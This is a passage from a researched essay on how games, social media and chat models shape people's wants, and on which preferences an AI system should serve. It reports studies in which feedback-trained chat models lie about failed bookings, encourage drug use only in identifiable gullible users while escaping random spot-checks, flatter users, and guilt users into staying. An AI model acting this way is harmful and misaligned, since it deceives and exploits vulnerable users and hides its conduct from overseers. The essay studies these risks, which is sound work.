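At the highest weight, users gave about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100, and the assistant's tone became more cheerful. The 9.7 percent increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats messages as independent, and one enthusiastic user may leave many hearts.

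The "bye" column shows how approval differs from continued play. People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. The matchmaking system had the opposite fault, because it counted a player going to bed as a loss. So training on approval doesn't necessarily keep people talking. Meta's team did choose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but that may only be because keen users both give more hearts and return more often.

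Unlike a puzzle game, a chat model can also persuade its users through conversation. The game can give Petra an easier board, but if she asks a chat model whether she was wrong to skip her brother's birthday, it can tell her she was right, give reasons and answer her doubts. It can change her opinion of the thing she wanted advice about, and she may then give it a thumbs-up. It can also adapt its answers to whatever she has told it about herself.

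### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chat model on user feedback could lead it to manipulate or deceive users. Testing on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they had language models play the users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the team retrained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

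The conversations started from 128,000 different situations in which people sought something like therapy, booked travel, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics. Within a few rounds, the model was behaving badly in all four kinds of situation. When a booking failed, for example, the user could not see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned it. So the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

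Not everybody rewards bad advice, so the team varied how many users did in the therapy conversations. In the most extreme version, only 2 percent gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the other 98 percent were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2 percent and to give everybody else proper advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

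This selective behavior is hard to catch. A tester who reads 20 conversations at random has a 67 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference after training. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the chat model then tried to talk people out of booking instead of lying to them.

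The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the team designed them to. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such people if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. It also provides little evidence about whether models change what users want, since most of these users knew what they wanted from the start. In the advice task, however, an undecided user might try something harmful with the model's encouragement, enjoy it, and give better ratings afterward. That comes closer to creating a want, but Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

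Their models were small even for 2024. Later work at Meta and OpenAI, with real users and far larger systems, confirmed that training on approval can go wrong. The problems ranged from needless goodbyes at Meta to an OpenAI model that urged people to act on impulse. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention testing whether its model treated vulnerable people differently, so the account is not evidence against targeting.

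### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

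Before release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

Here, revealed preference misled a company that was trying to find out what people liked. Perhaps the people who complained after the release were a different kind of user from those who had enjoyed the flattery in the test, or perhaps people liked it at first and then got tired of it. OpenAI's explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), is closer to the second. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over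 time.

### Whether people like being flattered

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models took the user's side. Their headline figure, that the models endorsed people's actions 49 percent more often than humans did, appears to be the average of three differences in percentage points (48, 51 and 47). The 51 is relative to a human rate of zero, because the team had picked posts in which an online forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39 percent of the time and the models apparently about 87 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones, but they leave little doubt that flattery was common.

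The team then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o. On a seven-point scale, people who got a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who got a critical one. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers 9 percent higher for quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

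However, the critical version was harsh. Its instructions were to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," according to the study's 2025 preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues). If Petra would rather return to a model that defended her than to one that scolded her, that doesn't show she prefers flattery to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval.

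In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging models without labels. A second pass stripped approving language out of the neutral model's answers. Of the participants, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering model, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

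Many people, then, do like flattery, at least after three exchanges. But 45 percent preferred one of the other two, and a company that trained a single model on the majority's choice would flatter them too. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that one default personality can't suit all 500 million of its weekly users.

Users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. The share of these conversations in the rated set also seemed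 to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were submitting ratings by the end.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They tested 1,200 goodbyes, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of each conversation. In 37 percent of cases the app replied manipulatively, such as by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at a secret it had yet to tell.

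In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally chat very little after saying goodbye, so the extra time may still be short. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, some of them to object, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

This resembles the offer of extra moves at eleven at night, except that Petra at least wants the moves. Someone who replies angrily doesn't necessarily want more conversation. The same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that measured only session length would damage its business without knowing it. The audit can't show whether developers wrote these replies into the apps or the models learned them in training.

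### Following people for weeks

A study can show in one conversation that people like flattery, but it needs more time to show a change in what they want. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or to no model. Those with a model discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. Most people still preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering model than with the neutral one.

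This difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. If flattery had gradually created a new want, the difference should have grown. People may already have wanted to feel understood and correctly judged that their model was good at making them feel that way.

More surprisingly, the flattering model's users were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral model's users (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by a machine makes friends seem worse by comparison. The effect is small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so another study should check it.

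#### Warmth and attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested wanting and liking directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They changed the internal activity of a Llama model to make it friendlier or colder by a chosen amount. The friendlier versions joked, expressed feelings and talked about themselves. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

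| Reported on a scale of 0 to 100 | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, all sessions | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |

As the weeks passed, people found the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder versions more engaging. A company that collected ratings only after first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people like a friendly model a month later. Moderately friendly versions were the most popular and produced the most attachment. A month of conversation with a friendly model had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health.

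Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting grew as liking declined, as in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. The pattern is real but modest. Engagement with the friendlier versions fell by only about three points out of 100 over the month. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Sadness about losing the model is different from a stronger desire to use it every day.

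The team also sorted people by how each person's ratings changed, and 23 percent felt more of this sadness while liking the model less. Some people would fall into that group by chance, so the effect of friendliness is more informative. Friendlier versions added one such person for every 23 users, which implies a share of roughly 25 percent instead of 21 percent.

At the end, 44 percent of participants took extra time to say goodbye to the model. That share was much higher than among people in a parallel study who had used the model only once, but the team did not assign people to the two studies at random. On average, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to the friendlier versions than to the colder ones.

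#### Transfer, persistence and endorsement

The difference in people's intention to seek AI companionship is the best evidence so far that a system changed what people wanted. People were randomly assigned to models, so the difference can't be explained by lonelier people choosing the friendlier ones. The question was about AI companionship in general, so the want seems to extend beyond the model in the study. But a six-point difference on a scale of intentions may not lead anyone to download an app. Some of the difference could also come from cold models putting people off, or from people discovering that they like chatting with a machine.

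Neither trial tested whether the change lasts, because both took their final measurements as access ended. Kirk and colleagues' parallel study found that a single conversation with a friendly model had no detectable effect on the same intention a month later, but this result doesn't show what happens a month after twenty conversations.

The other evidence on removal is anecdotal. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion. An update made it colder, and the user grieved and then left. The attachment survived the change, at least for a while, but people who post about such losses are not typical users. Leaving also suggests that this person wanted that companion more than AI companionship in general.

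Other studies that followed users give mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week study of an older chatbot in which people came to like it less, and a five-week study in which active users became more attached but not more dependent. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it at the start ended up more dependent. Part of their desire for it may have existed before the trial.

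Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaires. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) finds that young adults' own accounts of depending on AI don't match some of the scales researchers use, particularly on time spent. Someone who uses a chat model for six hours a day at work may not depend on it in a worrying way.

Hardly anyone has tested whether users endorse what they want from chat models. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Regretting the messages is some evidence that these users would not endorse having wanted the help, but there is no count of how many others were glad of it.

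Cheng and colleagues came close to running a proper test. After the last questions, they told each participant whether the model had been set up to agree or disagree with them. They could then have asked again how likely participants were to use it for similar questions. Anyone who still wanted to return to the flattering model would have been choosing it with a fair idea of why it had taken their side.

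## What the cases have in common, and when changing a want is wrong

The trials of friendly chat models came closer than any study of a game to showing that a system changed what people want. Here they are beside the other cases:

| Case | What the system measures | What it changes | Fitted to each person? | Causal evidence | Tests for a shaped want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzle boards | Rounds played in the past week | How readily tiles match | Yes | Strong: a large randomized experiment found more play | None tried properly |
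| Free coins for big spenders | Predicted risk of quitting | Who gets a gift | Yes | Fair: a randomized test found no clear effect | None tried |
| Matchmaking by churn risk | Recent results and who stops playing | Opponents | Yes | Weak: simulation only | None tried |
| *World of Warcraft* rewards | Tasks completed and time played | When rewards arrive | No | Weak: a model of ordinary play | None tried |
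| Loot boxes | Purchases | Prizes, by chance | Seldom | Weak on gambling: follow-up surveys | Persistence and transfer unclear; wanting without liking not found; endorsement not tried |
| Social media apps | Use of the app | The feed | Yes | Strong on habit: randomized payments to use less | Persistence partly met; endorsement failed for some of the use; others not tried |
| Chat models | Users' ratings | What the model says | Yes, within a conversation | Fair: randomized trials of three to four weeks | Transfer weakly met; wanting without liking modestly met; persistence not tried; endorsement hardly tried |

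No case has passed all four tests, mostly because hardly anyone has tried them. Game companies can randomly assign millions of players to different versions of a game, but they seldom ask players what they want. Academic researchers do ask, but they usually can't change a commercial game. In the chat trials, researchers did both because they ran the models themselves.

### What the loop keeps

The adaptive systems all rely on a proxy for what people enjoy, such as rounds played or thumbs-up ratings, and keep adjusting to raise it, often out of users' sight. A game designer quoted in The Escapist says that developers judge a game by whether many people play it and report having fun, and that "we don't tend to care why people want to play our game."

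Players can see only some of these adjustments. Whether a system adapts to each player matters less than it seems, because a company can also adapt a game to its players as a group. Suppose it tests two animations for opening a loot box and keeps the one that sells more boxes. The winner may be prettier, or it may give some people a new craving. The company keeps it either way, and nobody there has to intend the craving. Aagaard, Doherty and colleagues note that researchers often trace manipulative game designs to this kind of development, guided by retention and the revenue expected from each player. Adapting the game to each player speeds up the process and lets the company use a feature only on players who respond to it.

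### Tastes that never change

Perhaps none of this changes what people want. Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes.

Their argument depends on a broad notion of price. What people ultimately want, in this theory, is something they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. A music lover wants to appreciate music. The amount she appreciates in period $j$, $M_j$, depends on her listening time $t_j$ and her trained ear $S_j$, which improves with past listening. Leaving out the effect of schooling,

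$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots)$$

As her ear improves, she gets more appreciation from each hour of listening. She chooses more of it because it takes less time, while her taste for it stays the same. Stigler and Becker call this beneficial addiction.

Suppose Petra wants the satisfaction of finishing a good board. At first each board takes her 15 minutes and she wants to finish two a day, so she plays for 30 minutes. After some practice a board takes her 10 minutes, and because it takes less time she wants to finish four a day, so she plays for 40 minutes.

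Harmful addiction works the other way. The more heroin people have used, the more they need for the same euphoria. If they don't cut back much on euphoria as it takes more heroin to reach, they use more of the drug and get less pleasure from it. In a game, a thrill that used to take 10 minutes might now take 20. A player who once had three thrills a day and now settles for two would play for 40 minutes instead of 30. She would play more and enjoy it less even though her tastes hadn't changed, so rising play and falling pleasure wouldn't refute the theory.

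Stigler and Becker treat advertising in a similar way. A player who wants to impress people thinks a $10 rifle would earn her two units of admiration, at $5 a unit. Then the matchmaking software in Activision's patent pairs her with an expert who uses the rifle. She now expects five units, so the price per unit falls to $2 and she buys the rifle. Stigler and Becker allow that such beliefs may be mistaken, so a company could cheat its customers without changing their tastes.

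Mises Daily makes the obvious complaint that this defines changes of taste out of existence. Anything that looks like a new taste becomes a change in "consumption capital," the stock of skill and experience that a person brings to an activity. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later divided this capital into a personal stock built by past experience and a social one built by other people's influence. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by its predictions. The thesis predicts, for example, that a price rise should reduce the use of a harmfully addictive product only slightly. A game company could test this by varying the price of coins at random.

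The phone experiment is the hardest evidence for Stigler and Becker to explain, because people were willing to give up money for limits on their own screen time. Someone with stable tastes who plans ahead has little reason to pay for fewer choices. Stigler and Becker might answer that deciding takes effort and a limit saves people from making the same decision every evening. That may be part of it, but people also said they used their phones more than they thought ideal.

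Even if the theory is right, most of what critics of games worry about can still happen. Under the theory, a player's ultimate aims don't change, but a game can increase her demand for that game. If Petra wouldn't have this demand without the update, it is a shaped want, whatever deeper taste it comes from.

### People who were already vulnerable

A company that can find people who have trouble resisting an offer doesn't need to change what anyone wants. Suppose 1 percent of a game's million players have this trouble. One offer takes $40 from each of them and nothing from anyone else, for a total of $400,000. Another pleases everyone and earns 20 cents a player, or $200,000. A company that tests both and keeps the more profitable one ends up exploiting the 1 percent, perhaps without knowing they exist.

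Loot box spending looks very much like this, since a few players provide most of the revenue and heavy spending is linked to gambling problems. The chat model learned to give harmful advice only to the simulated users who rewarded it, which shows that software can find such people without being told to.

Every's *How Free to Play Video Games are Forced to Make Addicts* (2021) goes further, claiming that free-to-play companies must either take large sums from a few manipulated players or leave the business. That claim is too strong, since many games also earn money from advertising. The title says that companies *make* addicts, but the economic argument works just as well if companies only find them.

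The easier puzzle boards fit this view least well. The players who responded most had progressed quickly or been stuck on a level, which doesn't suggest special vulnerability. In *World of Warcraft*, more than two-thirds of players showed signs of habit, far too many to be a small vulnerable group.

A system can also make a person vulnerable. If a year of late-night offers leaves Petra less able to refuse them, the company that keeps making them may be exploiting a weakness that its earlier offers created.

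### Wants that were not there before

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought the main job of advertising was "to bring into being wants that previously did not exist," a view that Stigler and Becker quote but disagree with. Games seem well suited to creating new wants, such as the desire for a particular sword, because a player may spend hundreds of hours in a single game.

The strongest evidence that systems create wants comes from two studies outside games, the phone experiment and the trial of friendlier chat models. The effects in both were modest, and learning could partly explain them. But participants were assigned at random, so existing differences between people are unlikely to be the cause.

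Wooga's free coins had no detectable effect on how many of the company's best customers quit. This result is the hardest for this view to explain, because if games could easily create wants, they should also be able to revive an old one. However, the test was small, and one gift is a much weaker influence than months of play fitted to the player.

These views can all be right about different players. Exploitation probably explains much of the money spent on loot boxes. Most of the extra play on easier boards may come from progress being easier, which is a lower price in Stigler and Becker's sense. The case for new wants is strongest for chat models, where the trials tested for them.

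### Good games shape desire too

A serious objection to worrying about this at all is that every good game gives its players new desires. In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes friends opening a new board game. They have no interest in green tokens until they learn from the rules that whoever collects the most wins. They spend the evening struggling to get the tokens and plotting to steal them, then put them away in a plastic bag and stop caring about them.

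Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends. He distinguishes achievement play, in which people play because they really want to win, from striving play, in which they take on the wish to win for the sake of the struggle. For example, he and his wife are evenly matched at racquetball. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he might sensibly refuse because their games would become lopsided. Refusing would make no sense if he cared about winning for its own sake. During a game, though, he still has to try his hardest, or neither of them will enjoy it.

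So the desires in a good game may be designed to fail the persistence test. The player knows where they came from, and she can drop them. A company that aims for retention has a stake in which desires remain after the session. That isn't always sinister, since a striving player may come back next week for another good struggle, but it becomes a problem if she can no longer drop the goal.

Nguyen also describes a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him free cash in order to keep beating him. The story is funny because the boy has missed the point of trying to win, which includes letting the game end. The Electronic Arts system that maximized the expected number of rounds had much the same policy.

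Whether hidden help spoils a game depends on what makes games valuable. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that games are valuable because players achieve something difficult. On his view, secretly easier boards would give Petra less of an achievement than she believes. Nguyen replies that difficulty often matters because of the experience it produces, such as the feeling that one's abilities just fit the task. An easier board could give Petra more of that feeling if the old one was far too hard.

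Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that players keep game desires as separate as Nguyen suggests. She thinks people often go from striving to really wanting to win, and that habits of attention carry over from games into the rest of life. A parent who plays Monopoly to humor a child could become quicker to notice other people's financial weaknesses. Camp supports this with argument and her own experience, not experiments, so it remains a hypothesis that the transfer test could check.

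### When the score takes over

Nguyen himself describes how this can go wrong in *Value Capture* (2024). Value capture happens when someone has rich or still unformed values, meets a simplified version of them in their surroundings, and lets that version take over their decisions without adapting it. He gives the example of friends who brought Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday and skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps.

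Using a measure doesn't have to lead to capture. A walker who follows her step count for three months and then asks whether she feels any better is still in charge of it. She has been captured if she has stopped asking, or if "feeling better" has come to mean taking more steps.

Login streaks are an obvious candidate for a game changing a player's wants wrongly. GamesRadar+'s *When I was growing up games were designed to be fun* reports that a friend of Chris Wilson, who helped create the role-playing game *Path of Exile*, apparently hiked six kilometers through the woods with a laptop to save a login streak. The friend may have had a large reward at stake. But if he cared only about the length of the streak, that had replaced whatever he once liked about playing.

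Companies can be captured too, since Nguyen's account covers groups. A studio may set out to make something people love and adopt retention as a convenient sign of success. The studio has been captured once its staff settle every argument about whether a feature is fun by looking at retention.

Nguyen's objection to value capture applies even without force or deceit, and he grants that people often choose it and that it is sometimes worthwhile. He argues that large institutions need measures that work the same way everywhere, so the values people take from them fit no one in particular. An adaptive game partly escapes this criticism because it adjusts to each player. But the company decides what counts as a good fit, and a game tailored to keep Petra playing may suit her life no better than a standard one. In *Once you know "The Score," you'll see it everywhere*, an Audible interview about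 his latest book, Nguyen worries that people will "stop choosing and engineering our own scoring systems," in games as well as at work.

### Standards for objectionable influence

If shaping desire isn't wrong in itself, something else has to separate the chess teacher from the manipulator. Here is how five common standards apply to two of the cases:

| Standard | Easier puzzle boards | Loot boxes |
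|---|---|---|
| The designer conceals the influence | Yes | Partly: players see the box, and some games show the odds |
| The influence bypasses reasoning | Partly, if players mistake help for skill | Often, in the excitement after a rare prize |
| The player doesn't endorse the want | Unknown, but many might endorse it | Unknown, but heavy spenders with gambling problems may well not |
| The player can't easily leave | No | Mostly no, though a guaranteed prize makes stopping costly |
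| The designer gains at the player's cost | Hardly: about 20 minutes and 7 or 8 cents over a month | Yes for some players, who lose thousands of dollars |

Each standard gives odd results when used alone. Film composers frighten audiences with music that hardly anyone notices, and few people object to the concealment. A better question is whether the influence would persist if people were told about it, which the puzzle company could test by telling a random group of players about the easier boards.

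Whether a change bypasses reasoning is also too broad a test of whether it is wrong, because people seldom reason their way into loving a song. Bypassing reasoning is more troubling when the person would have rejected the want after thinking about it, as a player might reject the urge to open another loot box right after a rare win.

Anyone can leave a game by deleting it, but a collector who wants all 2,009 characters in the Japanese game has little prospect of finishing. The designer in The Escapist thinks it is easier to make a game ethical if it has a tangible finish line. That seems right, since players then at least know when they can stop.

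*Exploitative game design beyond the F2P debate* points out that hobbyists routinely spend thousands of dollars without anyone exploiting them, and that a game can rob people of their time without charging them anything. So the amount players spend can't settle whether a game exploits them. A stronger sign is that the company creates the problem it charges to solve. MediaSmarts' *Meaning and action in games* quotes a description of many free games as "designed to create pain points that can be relieved with money." In the puzzle game, the five-day wait at the gates fits this description much better than the easier boards do.

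Harm and endorsement seem to matter most. Concealment, bypassed reasoning and obstacles to leaving are bad largely because they stop people from noticing a harm or avoiding it. By this standard, the easier boards are a minor wrong at worst, while selling loot boxes to people with gambling problems is a serious one, even if the boxes created no new wants. The origin of a want still matters because a company can claim less credit for satisfying a want it caused.

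### When approval is also shaped

People's endorsement of a changed want can't settle whether the change was wrong if systems shape the endorsement too. The social theorist Jon Elster raised a similar problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls wants that adjust like this adaptive preferences. If society should give people what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no wrong. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them.

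People can also change their wants deliberately. A Stoic who trains himself not to care about luxury has adjusted to his circumstances too, but he planned the change, whereas the fox changed without realizing it. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the want could survive an honest explanation of how it arose. The Stoic's could, because he already knows how he changed it, but the fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew why he thought so.

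Elster's fox adjusts its wants to having too few options, whereas games usually add an option. But a new option can make the old ones less satisfying. For example, users of a flattering chat model were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral one. They could still see other people, but may have enjoyed it less because the model was more pleasant.

An honest explanation doesn't always help, because Otto could learn exactly how daily rewards built his habit and still approve of it. Nguyen notes that captured people can be wholehearted, like someone who cares only about money and pursues it with energy and enthusiasm. Asking such a person whether he approves of what he wants would not reveal that he had been captured.

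Asking Otto at another time helps a little. Before he started, he might have been appalled to hear that he would play six evenings a week, but he couldn't yet judge the game, just as people who have never played chess can't judge a life spent on it. After a month away, he might see the game more coolly, or he might have forgotten what was good about it. Researchers could also explain the reward system to players and to similar people who by chance had not played, and ask both groups whether they would want to want what Otto wants. If only the players said yes, they might have discovered something good or the game might have captured them, and their answers could sound the same in either case.

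## Which of a person's changing preferences should an AI system serve?

Otto would once have been appalled to play six evenings a week, and now he is glad to. An AI system built to give Otto what he wants could serve his earlier preference or his current one, and that goal doesn't specify which.

The same problem arises outside games. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It's unclear which instruction the assistant should follow, and the assistant may even have caused the change. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it could have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she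 isn't worried. She would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

### A model in which the judge can change

AI researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The system sees the state of the world, acts, and collects rewards from one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well, and call the result a dynamic reward MDP:

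$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

In Petra's tile-matching game, $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, such as her level and the board in front of her. $A$ is the set of actions the system can take, such as giving her an easier board. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states she could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how she judges what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that Petra, in state $\theta$, would give to action $a$ when it takes the world from $s$ to $s'$.

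The last part is the transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, which gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state. Because $\theta'$ depends on $a$, the system's actions can change how the person judges those actions.

To say that a system influenced somebody, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, with a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the path of a person's cognitive states over time, the system influences her when

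$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every policy that is best under that objective influences her. Influence here includes unplanned side effects and good influence, such as a chess teacher's.

This is close to the comparison in the definition of a shaped want, and game companies are unusually well placed to make it. A company that keeps a random group of players on the old version of a game already has people playing under something like $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, but it usually records only how much they play, not what they want. "Doing nothing" is also less neutral than it sounds. Somebody designed the gates on the normal boards in the puzzle experiment, and a chat model can hardly do nothing when a user asks it a question.

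### Boards that Petra dislikes at first

In the main example from the 2024 paper, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the idea now, but would want more of them once he believed them. The example's numbers also fit a player who dislikes a game feature at first but later comes to want it.

Suppose Petra likes hard boards and finds easy ones insulting. After one day of easy boards, however, she gets used to steady progress and can't bear to be stuck. A day of normal boards changes her back. The experiment on easier boards gave no evidence that anyone's tastes moved like this, but say that Petra's do, with these daily scores:

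| | Normal boards (doing nothing) | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Petra while she likes hard boards | +10 | −100 |
| Petra once she is used to easy ones | −100 | +100 |

A natural objective is to add up how Petra judges each day at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

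$H$ is the horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the system plans. Normal boards earn $10H$. Easier boards every day earn $-100$ on the first day and $100$ on each later one:

| Horizon | Normal boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | −100 |
| 2 days | 20 | 0 |
| 3 days | 30 | 100 |
| 30 days | 300 | 2,800 |

So a system that plans more than two days ahead will impose the easier boards. It counts Petra's objection, but the approval gained by overriding her outweighs it.

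A stronger objection to easier boards only means that the system must plan further ahead before it will impose them. If the first easy day scored −1,000, the system would still impose easier boards over any horizon of 13 days or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of problems with two reward functions, where the second can't change back to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however low the reward is at first.

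The fact that 2,800 is higher than 300 is a reason to give Petra the easier boards only if a point means the same to both versions of her, and nobody knows how to check that. If the scores came from asking her, the Petra who likes hard boards could also protect herself by saying −10,000, and the other Petra could respond with a bigger number.

The scores also don't show whether an influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to a second story, in which Diana is scrolling on the couch and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while she is tired but wants more nudges once she has energy. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, so no rule based only on the scores can satisfy them in both cases.

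One could object that the numbers omit something important, perhaps the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. They are probably right about systems that deal with every part of a person's life. A puzzle game is narrower, and its designers could at least list the few things they suspect are changing people.

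### Planning less far ahead

If long plans cause the problem, the obvious remedy is a shorter horizon. With a two-day horizon, Petra's game doesn't change what she wants. A system trained on short horizons also can't learn the kinds of influence that take many steps.

But a short horizon can create its own incentive. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system, which chooses the items a user sees, can offer clickbait or ordinary news. Clickbait earns more reward at first, but it makes the user lose trust in the recommendations, which lowers the reward afterward. A system that plans one step ahead picks clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it because of the later loss in reward. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In principle, though, a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to make people addicted.

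The right planning horizon therefore depends on which kind of influence is possible, and a single product may allow several kinds. In the puzzle experiment, shortening the horizon would have made little difference, because players with easier boards played more rounds on the first day. A system scored on rounds played would have had an incentive to make the game easier, however short its horizon.

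### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose judgment counts. Here is what each would do in the eased puzzle game over 30 days, if Petra starts out liking hard boards:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What Petra gets |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Petra as she is each day | Easier boards |
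| Final | Petra as she is at the end | Easier boards |
| Initial | Petra as she was at the start | Normal boards |
| Natural-shift | Petra as she would have been that day without easing | Normal boards |
| Constrained | Petra as she is each day, but the system may not change how her preferences develop | Normal boards |
| Myopic | Petra today, ignoring tomorrow | Normal boards |
| Privileged | One version of Petra, chosen by the designers | Depends on their choice |
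| Unambiguously desirable | Every version of Petra, each with a veto | Normal boards |

Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period come close to optimizing the real-time objective. So does the Electronic Arts system that maximized the expected number of rounds played, to the extent that playing more rounds reflects approval.

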